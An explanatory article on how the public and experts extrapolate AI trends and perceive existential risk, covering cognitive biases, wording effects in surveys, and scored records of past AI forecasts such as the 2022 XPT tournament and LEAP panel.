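# Getting People to Extrapolate AI Trends and Take Future Risk Seriously: What the Research Shows

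## The four steps between a trend and a response

Extrapolation means estimating future values by extending a measured trend. A tenant extrapolates when she guesses next year's rent from the last five years' rents. Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) also follows measurable trends, such as growth in the computing power used to train a system or in the length of the tasks a system can finish without help. Extending these trends gives a rough picture of what AI may be able to do in a few years. Some researchers think that picture includes existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a similarly permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

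Psychologists, forecasters and people who communicate about AI have studied how well the public and experts extrapolate, what people do with the result, and which interventions help. The interventions range from redrawn graphs and forecasting exercises to talks, debates and live demonstrations. They work on different problems, and it helps to split the way from a trend to a response into four steps:

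1. Projecting: the person extends the trend and arrives at roughly the right number.
2. Accepting: the person believes what that number implies about the world, with a suitable degree of confidence.
3. Judging: the person recognises how dangerous the implied situation would be.
4. Acting: the person gives the danger priority over other concerns, or does something about it.

The four steps are a convenient way to divide the process, not a theory of how the mind works. People merge the steps and sometimes take them in reverse, as when someone who does not want to act starts to doubt the number. This is an example of motivated reasoning, which means judging evidence in a way that favours the conclusion one wants.

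### How each step can fail: an early epidemic

Suppose a city of two million people has had 100 infections with a new virus, and the total doubles every three days. If nothing changes, the total will double ten times in 30 days and reach 102,400. This is exponential growth, which means growth by a constant percentage (here about 26% a day). A quantity that grows this way doubles at a regular interval, called the doubling time. If it starts at N and its doubling time is d, its value after time t is N × 2^(t/d).

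| Day | Doubling every 3 days | Doubling every 4 days | Adding 100 every 3 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 6 | 400 | 280 | 300 |
| 12 | 1,600 | 800 | 500 |
| 18 | 6,400 | 2,260 | 700 |
| 24 | 25,600 | 6,400 | 900 |
| 30 | 102,400 | 18,100 | 1,100 |

In the first week the three columns are hard to tell apart. By day 30 the fastest is more than 90 times the slowest. The doubling times of the two exponential columns differ by only one day, but the columns end far apart, so a small error in measuring the doubling time becomes a large error in the projection. No epidemic can follow the formula forever. If this one doubled every three days, it would infect every resident in about six weeks.

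Four residents have seen the same early counts. A shopkeeper notices that the total went up by 100 in three days and expects about a thousand more infections by the end of the month. She would believe a figure of 100,000 and close her shop because of it, but she never works it out. Psychologists call her error exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate how large an exponentially growing quantity will become. An engineer does the arithmetic correctly but doesn't believe the answer, because nothing like it has happened in his lifetime. He may be right, since epidemics do slow down, but so far he has only a feeling to go on. A student accepts that 100,000 people will catch the virus but imagines it will be no worse than a cold. A hospital manager expects mass illness and death but spends the week on the annual budget, because it is due and the health ministry has said nothing.

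The table above would help only the shopkeeper, because the other three already have the number or could work it out.

Real cases are messier, but people with good information can clearly fail at the later steps. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report*, published in November 2025, found that the warning signs were there once scientific advisers knew that the virus was causing more serious illness in China than officially reported and had spread beyond the country. Yet all four UK governments failed to appreciate the scale of the threat, partly because they relied on misleading assurances that the country was ready for a pandemic. They did not speed up their response, and the inquiry's chair, Baroness Heather Hallett, called February 2020 "a lost month". The Doctor, the British Medical Association's magazine, highlighted her finding that ministers took little action even when the virus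 had reached Italy. The prime minister did not chair a meeting of COBRA, the government's emergency committee, until March.

Hallett knew the outcome, and she acknowledged that a fair reader has to put the decisions in their context. This is hard to do once the outcome is known. In *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, the AI risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) describes an experiment about a city that had not hired a watcher for its drawbridge. Of the people who received only the information that the city had at the time, 76% thought a flood too unlikely to call for precautions. Of those who also learned that a flood had happened, 57% thought the city negligent. Telling a further group to avoid hindsight made almost no difference (56%). The same bias affects anyone who looks back at a failed forecast and decides that the truth was obvious.

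### Forecasts, benchmarks and experiments

A probability forecast gives the numerical chance that a stated event will happen by a stated date, such as a 70% chance that the city's hospitals will be full by 1 May. A single forecast is hard to call right or wrong, but a long series is easier to check, because about 70% of the events that a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance will happen.

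Most people are badly calibrated. Yudkowsky summarises experiments by Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa, who asked people general knowledge questions and had them give ranges they were 98% sure contained the true answers. Of 1,000 ranges, 426 missed the true answer, when about 20 should have. After feedback and a long explanation of calibration, another group cut its misses from 34% to 19%, still far above 2%. Superforecasters are people with top records in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions. Their records are good evidence of skill on similar questions, but less direct evidence of skill on a new technology.

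A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to score AI systems. When researchers give the same tasks to each new system, the scores form a trend. Because no score can exceed 100%, the trend has to flatten at some point, even if the systems keep improving.

Researchers can test whether a graph or a talk changes what people believe by running a randomised experiment. They randomly assign participants to a group that sees the graph or to a control group that does not, then compare the two groups' answers. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average in everything else, so if their answers differ by more than luck would explain, researchers can attribute the difference, called the treatment effect, to the graph.

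Studies use different scales, so researchers often divide the effect by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers spread around the average. If people rate their concern from 0 to 100, the standard deviation is 20 points, and the graph raises the average by 4 points, then the effect size is 0.2 standard deviations. That is enough to move someone from the middle of the control group to about its 58th percentile. By a common convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. These labels don't account for the time or money an intervention takes, so a small effect from a free graph may be worth more than a medium one from a two-day course.

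### What makes a hazard feel dangerous

Research on judgmental forecasting, in which people forecast by judgement instead of with a statistical formula, is mostly about the projecting step. It covers how people extend a line by eye, how accurate experts are and whether practice helps. Research on risk perception starts at a later step. It examines why people find one hazard alarming and another ordinary even when the second kills more people.

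The best-known answer comes from the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Slovic and others asked members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon, and their husbands, to rate 30 activities and technologies on nine scales. The scales included whether people take on the risk voluntarily, whether they can use skill to avoid harm, whether the risk is new, how well science understands it, whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers, and whether people can think about it calmly or dread it at gut level. The ratings tended to vary together along two dimensions. "Dread risk" covers hazards that people dread and see as catastrophic and fatal; Slovic's later studies also included lack of control. "Unknown risk" covers hazards that are new and poorly understood, with delayed effects.

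Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the study in *What makes risk acceptable?* (2016) with 83 Americans recruited online in 2013. The ranking of the 30 hazards had hardly changed in 35 years, and the same two dimensions appeared, but dread counted for more than before. The researchers told participants to consider the risk of dying. On a scale where the least risky item got a 10, participants still gave nuclear power an average of 64 and motor vehicles 50, even though cars kill and injure many more people every year.

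The sample was small, and the list, copied from 1978, did not include AI. But if the same dimensions shape how people see AI, a correct projection does not determine how alarming they will find it. Someone who pictures a familiar office program and someone who pictures an uncontrollable machine could accept the same forecast and react in opposite ways, and neither reaction would show how likely the harm is.

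### From general biases to beliefs about AI

Yudkowsky's chapter describes about a dozen biases, or predictable errors, and considers how each might affect people's thinking about a global disaster. Several bear on particular steps. For example, people on flood plains tend to treat the worst flood in their recent experience as the worst that can happen. Yudkowsky suggests that people may likewise underestimate the risk of extinction because humanity has never experienced it, which would be a failure of acceptance.

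His example for the judging step is scope neglect, the tendency to respond in much the same way to problems of very different sizes. When researchers asked three groups what they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds, the average answers were $80, $78 and $88. People were only somewhat more sensitive to scale when human lives were at stake. As the stated death rate from contaminated drinking water rose 600-fold, the amount they would pay to remove the risk rose fourfold. His example for the acting step is a set of bystander experiments by Bibb Latané and John Darley, who let smoke seep into a room. Of the people who sat there alone, 75% left to report it, but only 10% did so when two of the experimenters' helpers sat beside them and ignored the smoke.

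*Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts* (Davies and Roy-Stang, 2025) extends the list to about 20 biases and applies each one to AI. The additions include normalcy bias, the tendency to expect events to unfold as usual despite signs of a threat, and the ostrich effect, the tendency to avoid unwelcome information. The paper also recommends remedies, such as countering hindsight bias by writing down the reasons for a forecast when making it and consulting the record afterwards.

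Most of this is inference from other fields. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that there was "not yet experimental literature specific to the psychology of existential risks". In 2025, Davies and Roy-Stang still mostly write that a bias "could" or "might" distort beliefs about AI, and they propose experiments to check. One would test for the bystander effect by surveying people who see more than a 5% chance of catastrophe this century. If the effect applies, those who think others are doing nothing should be the least likely to act.

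The inference from birds and smoke to AI is plausible, but it calls for caution because some of the borrowed findings are shaky in their own field and others conflict. Davies and Roy-Stang acknowledge that the theory that willpower tires like a muscle is shaky. Yudkowsky reports that paying people for accuracy did not weaken anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant first number on a later estimate, but Davies and Roy-Stang cite a newer experiment in which payment did.

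The same bias can push people's estimates of AI risk in either direction. People who judge likelihood by how easily examples come to mind (the availability heuristic) may underestimate the risk of extinction because they have no example to recall, or overestimate it because they have just watched a film about killer robots. Researchers have to measure which effect is stronger in a given audience, so even a modest experiment on beliefs about AI is often more informative than a famous result about something else.

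### The standard of success

An intervention should be judged by whether it makes people's beliefs more accurate and their responses more proportionate to the risk, not by whether it leaves them more worried. For some people, greater accuracy means a lower estimate. A resident who expects the virus to kill half the city, when the evidence points to one person in a hundred, needs correcting as much as the shopkeeper does, and a talk that raises everybody's estimate makes his less accurate. Davies and Roy-Stang write that constant predictions of doom may also lead people to overestimate the danger of AI, and that a few unusual failures may prompt unnecessary precautions.

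Accuracy is easiest to check for projections, since they can eventually be compared with what happened. Proportionate action is harder to define. Inaction alone is weak evidence of bias, because a person can accept that a risk is grave and still reasonably do little about it if nothing she can do would help or if she has more urgent duties.

Knowledge of biases can also make people reason worse. Yudkowsky warns that every uncomfortable truth will seem to fit some psychological error, so a person who knows about biases can use them to dismiss any argument. "If there are no factual errors, then what matters the psychology?" he asks. He advises first showing where the other person has the facts wrong. This applies to people who warn about AI as much as to those who dismiss the warnings. A listener who doubts a steep projection may be underestimating exponential growth or may know a good reason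 why the trend will flatten, and finding out which requires evidence about that trend.

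## Finding out what an audience already expects

Most Americans in late 2026 already seem to believe that AI will advance, although speakers who want people to take AI seriously often assume that their listeners do not. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an October poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC in which 64% of US adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the speed was about right and 8% said it was too slow. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

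Someone who already thinks AI is moving too fast gains little from an hour of graphs about its speed. She may still underestimate how far AI will go, or think of the danger only as lost jobs, or have no idea what she could do about it. Each of these calls for a different talk, and the speaker has to ask to find out which one she needs.

Opinion polls rarely show what an audience expects, because most of their questions combine several judgements. The answer "too fast" combines a belief about speed with a judgement about whether that speed is good, so two people with the same forecast can give opposite answers. A question about survival has a similar problem. In September 2026, pollsters at Quinnipiac University asked Americans, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" 38% were very concerned and 35% were somewhat concerned. Roser (2026), in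 *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, takes this to mean that 73% believe there is a risk. That is fair if any risk counts, but a person can be very concerned about a one-in-a-thousand chance of human extinction. The poll doesn't measure how likely people think the threat is, or when they expect it.

### What Americans expect by 2030

The most detailed recent comparison of expectations is *The AI expectations gap*, from Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models. In August 2026, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues asked 10,980 US adults and 1,334 Anthropic staff mostly the same questions. Respondents said when AI would be able to do each of eight tasks as well as a skilled professional, whether or not anyone would use it for that. The tasks ranged from writing an everyday email to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery. The two groups had similar views of what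 AI can do now, but 39% of US adults expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 91% of staff.

The difference between the staff's answers and the public's doesn't prove that the public is wrong. Anthropic's staff have the advantage of using the newest systems every day, but they also chose to work at an AI company, and many of them stand to gain if AI advances quickly. We can only tell whether people close to the technology forecast it better by checking their past forecasts. Also, 39% is a large share of people to describe as not believing in AI progress.

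The 39% figure has weaknesses too. According to Park's (2026) Korean summary of the survey, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, the polling company Morning Consult recruited the public sample from an online panel that anyone can join. Roser leaves such opt-in panels out of his comparison because their results can be badly wrong. In one opt-in poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, but only 3% did when Pew Research Center put the same question to a randomly recruited panel. The researchers also dropped "don't know" answers, which made up 12% to 21% of responses depending on the question. Including them would have lowered the 39% to between 31% and 34%. Morning Consult repeated the survey in September with 7,613 adults, and the figure rose to 44%. This is some evidence that the first result wasn't a fluke, but repeating the survey can't correct a bias that both samples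 share.

The two groups were even further apart about their own jobs. On average, US workers expected AI to be able to do 28% of their working hours by 2030, and staff expected 75%. Only 5% of US workers thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work, compared with over half of the staff. Some of the gap surely comes from differences between the jobs. Anthropic's staff work mainly at computers, whereas a roofer or a nurse can expect major scientific discoveries by 2030 and reasonably doubt that AI will do most of her shift. Some of it may also be a failure of acceptance, in which people believe in the trend but don't expect it to affect their own work. Meikle's (2018) dissertation, *Unaware or Unaccepting*, cites a Gallup poll with that pattern: most Americans thought AI would eliminate jobs, but not theirs.

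Among both the public and the staff, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong in the two groups. Sacher and colleagues conclude that the groups have had different experiences of what AI can do, but do not seem to have different theories of the labour market. Among US adults who use AI at work, 26% said a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI, compared with 59% of staff. The link between the forecasts is a correlation, so it doesn't prove that people who raised their forecast of AI's abilities would also raise their forecast of unemployment. But it suggests that a speaker on this topic should look for disagreement about what AI will be able to do, rather than about what would follow.

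Other surveys also find that most people expect AI to matter. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) found in May 2026 that 18% of US adults said AI already heavily influenced their daily routine and another 45% expected it to within five years. Only 16% thought it would never affect them significantly. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports an October survey of more than 7,300 adults, who expected AI to grow the economy but not employment.

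The public is also more pessimistic than experts about AI's long-term effects. In Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, based on an August 2024 survey of 5,410 adults, 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive impact on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 56% of AI experts. A speaker who assumed that the public was less worried than experts would have been wrong on this question.

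### Where disbelief is real

Many people in Sweden doubt that AI will reach the most dramatic milestones. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025) reports a survey conducted between June and October 2024. Of the 4,046 randomly sampled adults invited, 1,026 responded. They said whether AI would lead to each of six developments and, if so, when. Five of the six are shown here.

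| Development | Within 10 years | Later | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major medical breakthroughs | 57.3% | 25.3% | 17.4% |
| Very large increase in unemployment | 27.8% | 13.1% | 59.1% |
| Very large deterioration of democracy | 27.8% | 10.9% | 61.3% |
| AI doing all types of jobs as well as humans | 13.1% | 15.2% | 71.6% |
| Superintelligent machines beyond human control | 9.5% | 24.5% | 66.1% |

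Many respondents doubted particular outcomes rather than progress in general. Nearly three quarters said that AI would never do all jobs as well as people, but most of these same people expected medical breakthroughs, many of them within a decade.

The last two rows are also odd, because more people expected superintelligent machines beyond human control than expected machines that could do every job. A superintelligent machine should be able to do ordinary jobs such as accounting, so either some respondents were inconsistent or they took "all types of jobs" to include things they think a machine can never do, such as comforting a patient. The format may also have exaggerated people's doubt, because the questions offered only "will" and "will not". Someone who thought an outcome had a 30% chance had to choose "will not", and the researchers counted that answer as "never".

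### Behind on the news, early on the future

Two studies in Meikle's dissertation, from the years before chatbots, together show that people can be wrong about the current state of AI without being slow to expect future advances.

In Study 1, 213 Americans recruited online in September 2017 gave the year when they thought computers or robots had done, or would be able to do, each of 12 tasks. They could also answer "never". According to Meikle, AI had already done four of the tasks. The median answer was 2020 for beating a person in an image-matching contest (done in 2015), beating a poker professional (done earlier in 2017) and scanning legal documents for errors (also done earlier in 2017). For the fourth task, identifying types of cancer in patients, the median was 2030, and 15% of participants answered "never".

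More than half the participants placed each of these feats in the future. Meikle predicted this from exponential growth bias, but the study can't show that the bias was responsible. Participants could have known that a computer had beaten poker professionals that January just by reading about it, without projecting any trend. Some may also have had a stricter standard in mind than Meikle did. Meikle's main example for cancer is a television report about IBM's Watson system, which picked the same treatments as doctors in 99% of cases. A participant could know about that and still think reliable diagnosis was years away.

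Study 2 tested whether laypeople also expect future progress to be slower than experts do. Meikle gave 388 Americans questions that other researchers had already put to AI experts. One group estimated when there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of "high-level machine intelligence", which he defined as AI that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The other estimated when a computer would pass an hour-long Turing test, in which a human questioner can't tell from typed answers whether they come from a person or a machine. The median answers for the two higher probabilities were:

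| Milestone | Laypeople | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence, 50% chance | 2040 | 2045 |
| High-level machine intelligence, 90% chance | 2055 | 2075 |
| Turing test, 50% chance | 2030 | 2040 |
| Turing test, 90% chance | 2050 | 2075 |

Meikle had predicted that the laypeople would give later dates, but their dates were earlier in every row, and he reported finding no support for his hypothesis.

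The comparison is rough. Meikle didn't have the experts' individual answers, so he couldn't run a significance test. The experts had also answered years earlier, and those asked about the Turing test were 21 people at a single conference in 2009. The difference is larger when counted from the year each group answered. The experts expected an even chance of a computer passing the test after 31 years, and the laypeople after 13. Still, nothing in these results suggests that the public needed persuading that human-level AI was possible within their lifetimes.

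The two studies suggest different approaches for a speaker. Telling the participants in Study 1 what AI could already do would have helped them, because a projection from an outdated starting value goes wrong even if the arithmetic is correct. Participants in Study 2 already expected human-level AI before 2045, so telling them it might arrive by then would have suggested a later date than their own. By 2026, if the Anthropic survey is a guide, the public largely knew what AI could already do.

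### How wording moves the answers

These dates shift easily with the wording of the question. Researchers can ask for the year by which an event has a given chance of happening, or for the chance that it happens by a given year. The two questions are logically equivalent, but they can produce different answers. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) used both in a May 2024 survey of 825 US adults and 582 AI researchers. They asked when AI would have subjective experience, meaning the capacity to perceive and feel, not when it would reach some level of ability. Members of the public who named a year gave a median of 2075 for a 90% chance, while those who named a probability gave a median of 60% for 2100, 25 years later.

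One likely reason is that people naming a year couldn't answer "never". The public gave a median 25% chance that AI will never have subjective experience, and someone who believes that can't consistently name a year by which the chance of it reaches 90%. When Dreksler and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers, the curves' midpoints did not differ significantly between the two formats. The problem is therefore worst at high probabilities. Meikle's Study 2 also asked for years, and the wording he reports doesn't invite anyone to say "never", so the public's early dates for a 90% chance are somewhat suspect.

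In 2023, the median forecast in the AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which has tracked US opinion since 2021, was that sentient AI would arrive in five years. A year later, in the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, the public's median year for a 50% chance of AI having subjective experience was 2050. Opinion is unlikely to have moved by two decades in a year. The surveys used different definitions and questions, and most people have probably never had a settled date in mind. The AIMS respondents were still concerned about advanced AI, with 63% supporting a ban on AI that is smarter than humans.

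Wording also affects experts' answers. Fors Connolly and colleagues describe a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, who gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at all tasks by 2047. When the question was about all occupations becoming fully automatable, the date for a 50% chance was 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so a gap of 69 years is hard to justify. If an audience is asked when "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) will arrive and the term isn't defined, the answers can't be compared, because one listener may think of the chatbot on her phone and another of a machine that can run a hospital. A question that specifies a task, a standard of performance and a date avoids most of this problem. Trying the question on a few people first can also show whether they understand it. Meikle checked one sentence of his instructions with 32 people and found that two had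 not understood it.

The most extreme wording effect appears in estimates of small probabilities. When the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, asked people for the risk of human extinction as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When it asked for the risk as "1 in X", with examples of other unlikely events as a guide, the median was 1 in 15 million, a 750,000-fold difference.

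Neither number is obviously what people really think. On a scale from 0 to 100, people may use 5% to mean "small but not zero", and few will think of typing 0.00001. But the examples may have pulled answers down towards themselves, an effect called anchoring. A speaker could present the first number as proof that the public is alarmed, or the second as proof that it isn't worried at all. It is safer to ask whether people think the risk is larger or smaller than a familiar one, and to keep the same format when repeating the question.

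### What did the LEAP experts forecast?

A dispute over a survey of experts shows that wording can also cause problems after people have answered. The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), launched in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) covers the first three rounds, on general AI progress, AI's use in science and its adoption by society. One question described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, outcompetes any human software engineer and develops cures for cancer on its own.

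*Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario and a 28% chance of the slow one. A commenter objected that this did not match the report and that the institute had quite possibly misreported the result. The panellists had predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened, rather than the probability of each scenario.

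The difference matters because the average doesn't distinguish between panellists who give the same answer for different reasons. Suppose a panellist thinks there is a 23% chance of progress so dramatic that everyone will choose "rapid", and that otherwise nobody will. She answers 23%, and the institute's summary describes her view correctly. Another panellist is sure that progress will be moderate but expects 23% of her colleagues to choose "rapid" anyway. She also answers 23%, although she sees almost no chance of rapid progress. The options were also limited, so a panellist who expected AI to stall completely would have had to predict votes for "slow". The 23% is best described as the share of the panel that experts expect to choose "rapid". Finding the probability they assign to that scenario would require asking for it directly.

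### Four questions to ask first

A speaker can learn most of what she needs from four questions on an anonymous form, one for each step. The wording below is an example, and the figures in the first question are invented.

1. Projecting: "Two years ago an AI system could finish tasks that take a person 1 hour. Last year it was 4 hours, and now it is 16. If growth continues at the same rate, what will it be in two years?"
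2. Accepting: "How likely is it, from 0% to 100%, that by the end of 2030 AI will be able to do this task as well as an experienced professional, without help? What is most likely to stop it?" The task should be one that the audience knows well.
3. Judging: "Suppose AI can do that. How likely is it to lead to this particular harm within five years, and how serious would the harm be?"
4. Acting: "Where would you rank this among the six issues on the list? What have you done about it in the past year, and what kept you from doing more?"

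It is better to ask the second question first, because doing the calculation may change what people believe. The phrase "if growth continues at the same rate" separates the arithmetic from what people believe will happen. The correct answer to the calculation is 256 hours. Someone who answers 40 has added 12 hours a year instead of multiplying by four, and a clearer graph may help them.

If she answers 256 but gives a low probability in the second question, more practice with growth won't help, and her reason for the low probability matters more than the exact figure. "The data centres will run out of electricity" is a factual claim, and the right response is evidence about electricity. "It just sounds absurd" is closer to the engineer's reaction to the epidemic figure. A listener can also get the arithmetic badly wrong and still expect powerful AI soon, perhaps because she trusts an expert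 who expects it, so correcting her arithmetic may change her view very little.

A high answer to the second question and a low one to the third may mean that she hasn't thought about the harm, or that she has and has good reasons to doubt it. Asking her how the harm would come about can show which. If only her fourth answer is low, she may not know of anything useful to do, and more evidence of danger is unlikely to help. Great alarm without a forecast to support it also needs correcting.

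The speaker should look at individual forms before calculating an average. Fors Connolly and colleagues sorted their Swedish respondents into three groups by their pattern of answers. The largest group (47% of respondents) was mostly optimistic, and its members had an 11% probability of expecting uncontrollable superintelligence. Members of the next largest group (42%) had a 65% probability of expecting it. An average across the two groups would suggest a mildly worried audience, when most people in it are much more or much less worried than that.

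## Checking past AI forecasts against events

A speaker can decide which of an audience's forecasts need correcting by looking at how earlier forecasts turned out. In the past few years, most forecasters underestimated how quickly AI would improve at maths, coding and exams, in one case by almost three decades. But they were roughly right about the wider economy, and some heads of AI companies expected faster progress than occurred.

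### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022, finishing a month before the release of ChatGPT. The institute reports that 169 people took part, some of them superforecasters and the rest experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but other accounts reverse the two numbers.

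Participants made forecasts in four stages. They had incentives both to be accurate and to write arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate, although, as Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, neither group moved the other much. The tournament had 172 questions, and the answers to 38 were known by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened on four AI questions:

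| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition maths problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Giving a low probability to one event that then happens isn't necessarily a mistake, but doing so four times looks much worse. These four results are closer to one big surprise than to four separate ones, though, because better language models raised all the scores together. If the outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' figures about 1 in 500.

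The same people were too optimistic about green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, but the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, but the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million. So the participants did not underestimate technology in general, and telling them that technology always moves faster than people think would have made their hydrogen forecasts worse.

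The climate results also help explain why the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. The experts were more optimistic on both subjects, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen and carbon capture. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to rule out luck. Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical score would have been at about the 3rd percentile of participants.

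Individual forecasters did not beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not beat the extended trend. This result covers all 38 questions, and the formulas did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. The result suggests that forecasters should have a specific reason for departing from the trend, though it doesn't prove that extending the trend is the best way to forecast AI.

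### Forecasts made in 2025

Forecasters had much more information by 2025, when ChatGPT was over two years old, but most still underestimated how fast AI would progress. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. Todd, a writer, had argued in March 2025 that AI might match human abilities across the board by 2030. In August 2025 he joined LEAP, the panel whose "rapid progress" question caused the dispute over wording.

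| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard maths problems with checkable answers) | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (contest programming problems) | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at an 80% success rate | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
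| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

An AI's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Annualised revenue is what a company would earn in a year at its current pace.

The size of the errors varies a lot. Superforecasters were off by only about six months on revenue. On FrontierMath, Todd expected a score of 97% in 2030, but AI got close to that level more than three years early. He was more optimistic than most of the panel on both benchmarks, so the typical panellist was further off.

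According to Todd, superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, AI experts did somewhat better, and the leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic. He suggests that when a company leader said something would happen in six months, expecting it in six to 18 months would have been pretty accurate.

This bears on whether people close to the technology forecast it better, which the survey of Anthropic's staff could not show. When *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* appeared in 2025, the vast majority of its forecasts predicted much slower progress than company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence implied. On the questions Todd scored, the leaders have been closer to the truth so far. But he scored only a handful of measures, mostly of technical ability or sales, and nobody can yet score the warnings about superintelligence. He also had an obvious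 interest in finding that sceptics were wrong, although he judges his own forecasts just as harshly.

*Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) covers a survey from April and May 2026 that asked the panel again about timelines, including for the "rapid progress" scenario. A speaker describing what experts think today should use these newer answers, not the panel's 2025 forecasts.

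### Mathematics

The largest known miss was a forecast about mathematics. In December 2024, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, surveyed researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes the survey as the largest of AI researchers at the time. AI Impacts asked them when AI would solve a major open maths problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. According to Todd, the researchers' median answer was about 2054.

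In September 2026, AI seems to have solved the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Todd notes that formal validation could take several years, but by October AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems. That makes the median forecast about 28 years too late, for an event less than two years away when the forecast was made.

Forecasters who answered later did better, but not by much. The median LEAP expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. That forecast hasn't been shown to be wrong. But if the 60% were spread evenly over 15 years, each year would get only four percentage points, and what happened in September 2026 would still have been a shock. Todd gave a 7% chance of a solution by December 2027, which he now calls "woefully off". He had expected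 new ideas to be much harder for AI than difficult problems with known answers.

A few people expected something like this. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted that AI would soon produce world-class mathematicians, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy". *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly collection of public forecasts, includes one from 2024 that gave a 60% chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize problem during 2025. Anyone scoring that forecast at the end of 2025 would have marked it wrong, but if the Navier–Stokes solution holds up, it missed by about nine months, far less than the researchers' median forecast did.

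### The researchers who were right in 2016

AI researchers haven't always underestimated the speed of progress. In the 2016 version of the AI Impacts survey, 352 researchers forecast when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a high school history essay. In his 2023 essay *Through a Glass Darkly*, Scott Alexander compared their median dates with what had happened. Six milestones had come later than expected and six had come earlier, so he judged the survey "just right". The researchers had even given 2023 as the date for the history essay.

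Grace repeated the survey in summer 2022, with the same questions and mostly different researchers. By Alexander's count, AI had reached nine of the milestones, and this time all nine came earlier than the median forecast. Eight fell outside the range that the researchers were 90% sure of. AI had already reached some of the milestones when the researchers answered. For example, a poker program had beaten top professionals in 2019, but the 2022 median forecast for that milestone was 2027. ChatGPT came out three months after the survey and reached five more milestones, which the researchers had predicted were between four and ten years away.

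Alexander suspects that the success in 2016 was partly luck. Some researchers may choose a number of years that sounds reasonable rather than a date. Someone who thinks of a problem as "hard, but not impossible" may always say six years. She would be right in 2016 about something that happens in 2022, but wrong if she gave the same answer in 2022. The median dates would have moved back by six years between the surveys if everyone did this, and not at all if everyone stuck to a date. The typical milestone moved back by three years, halfway between the two.

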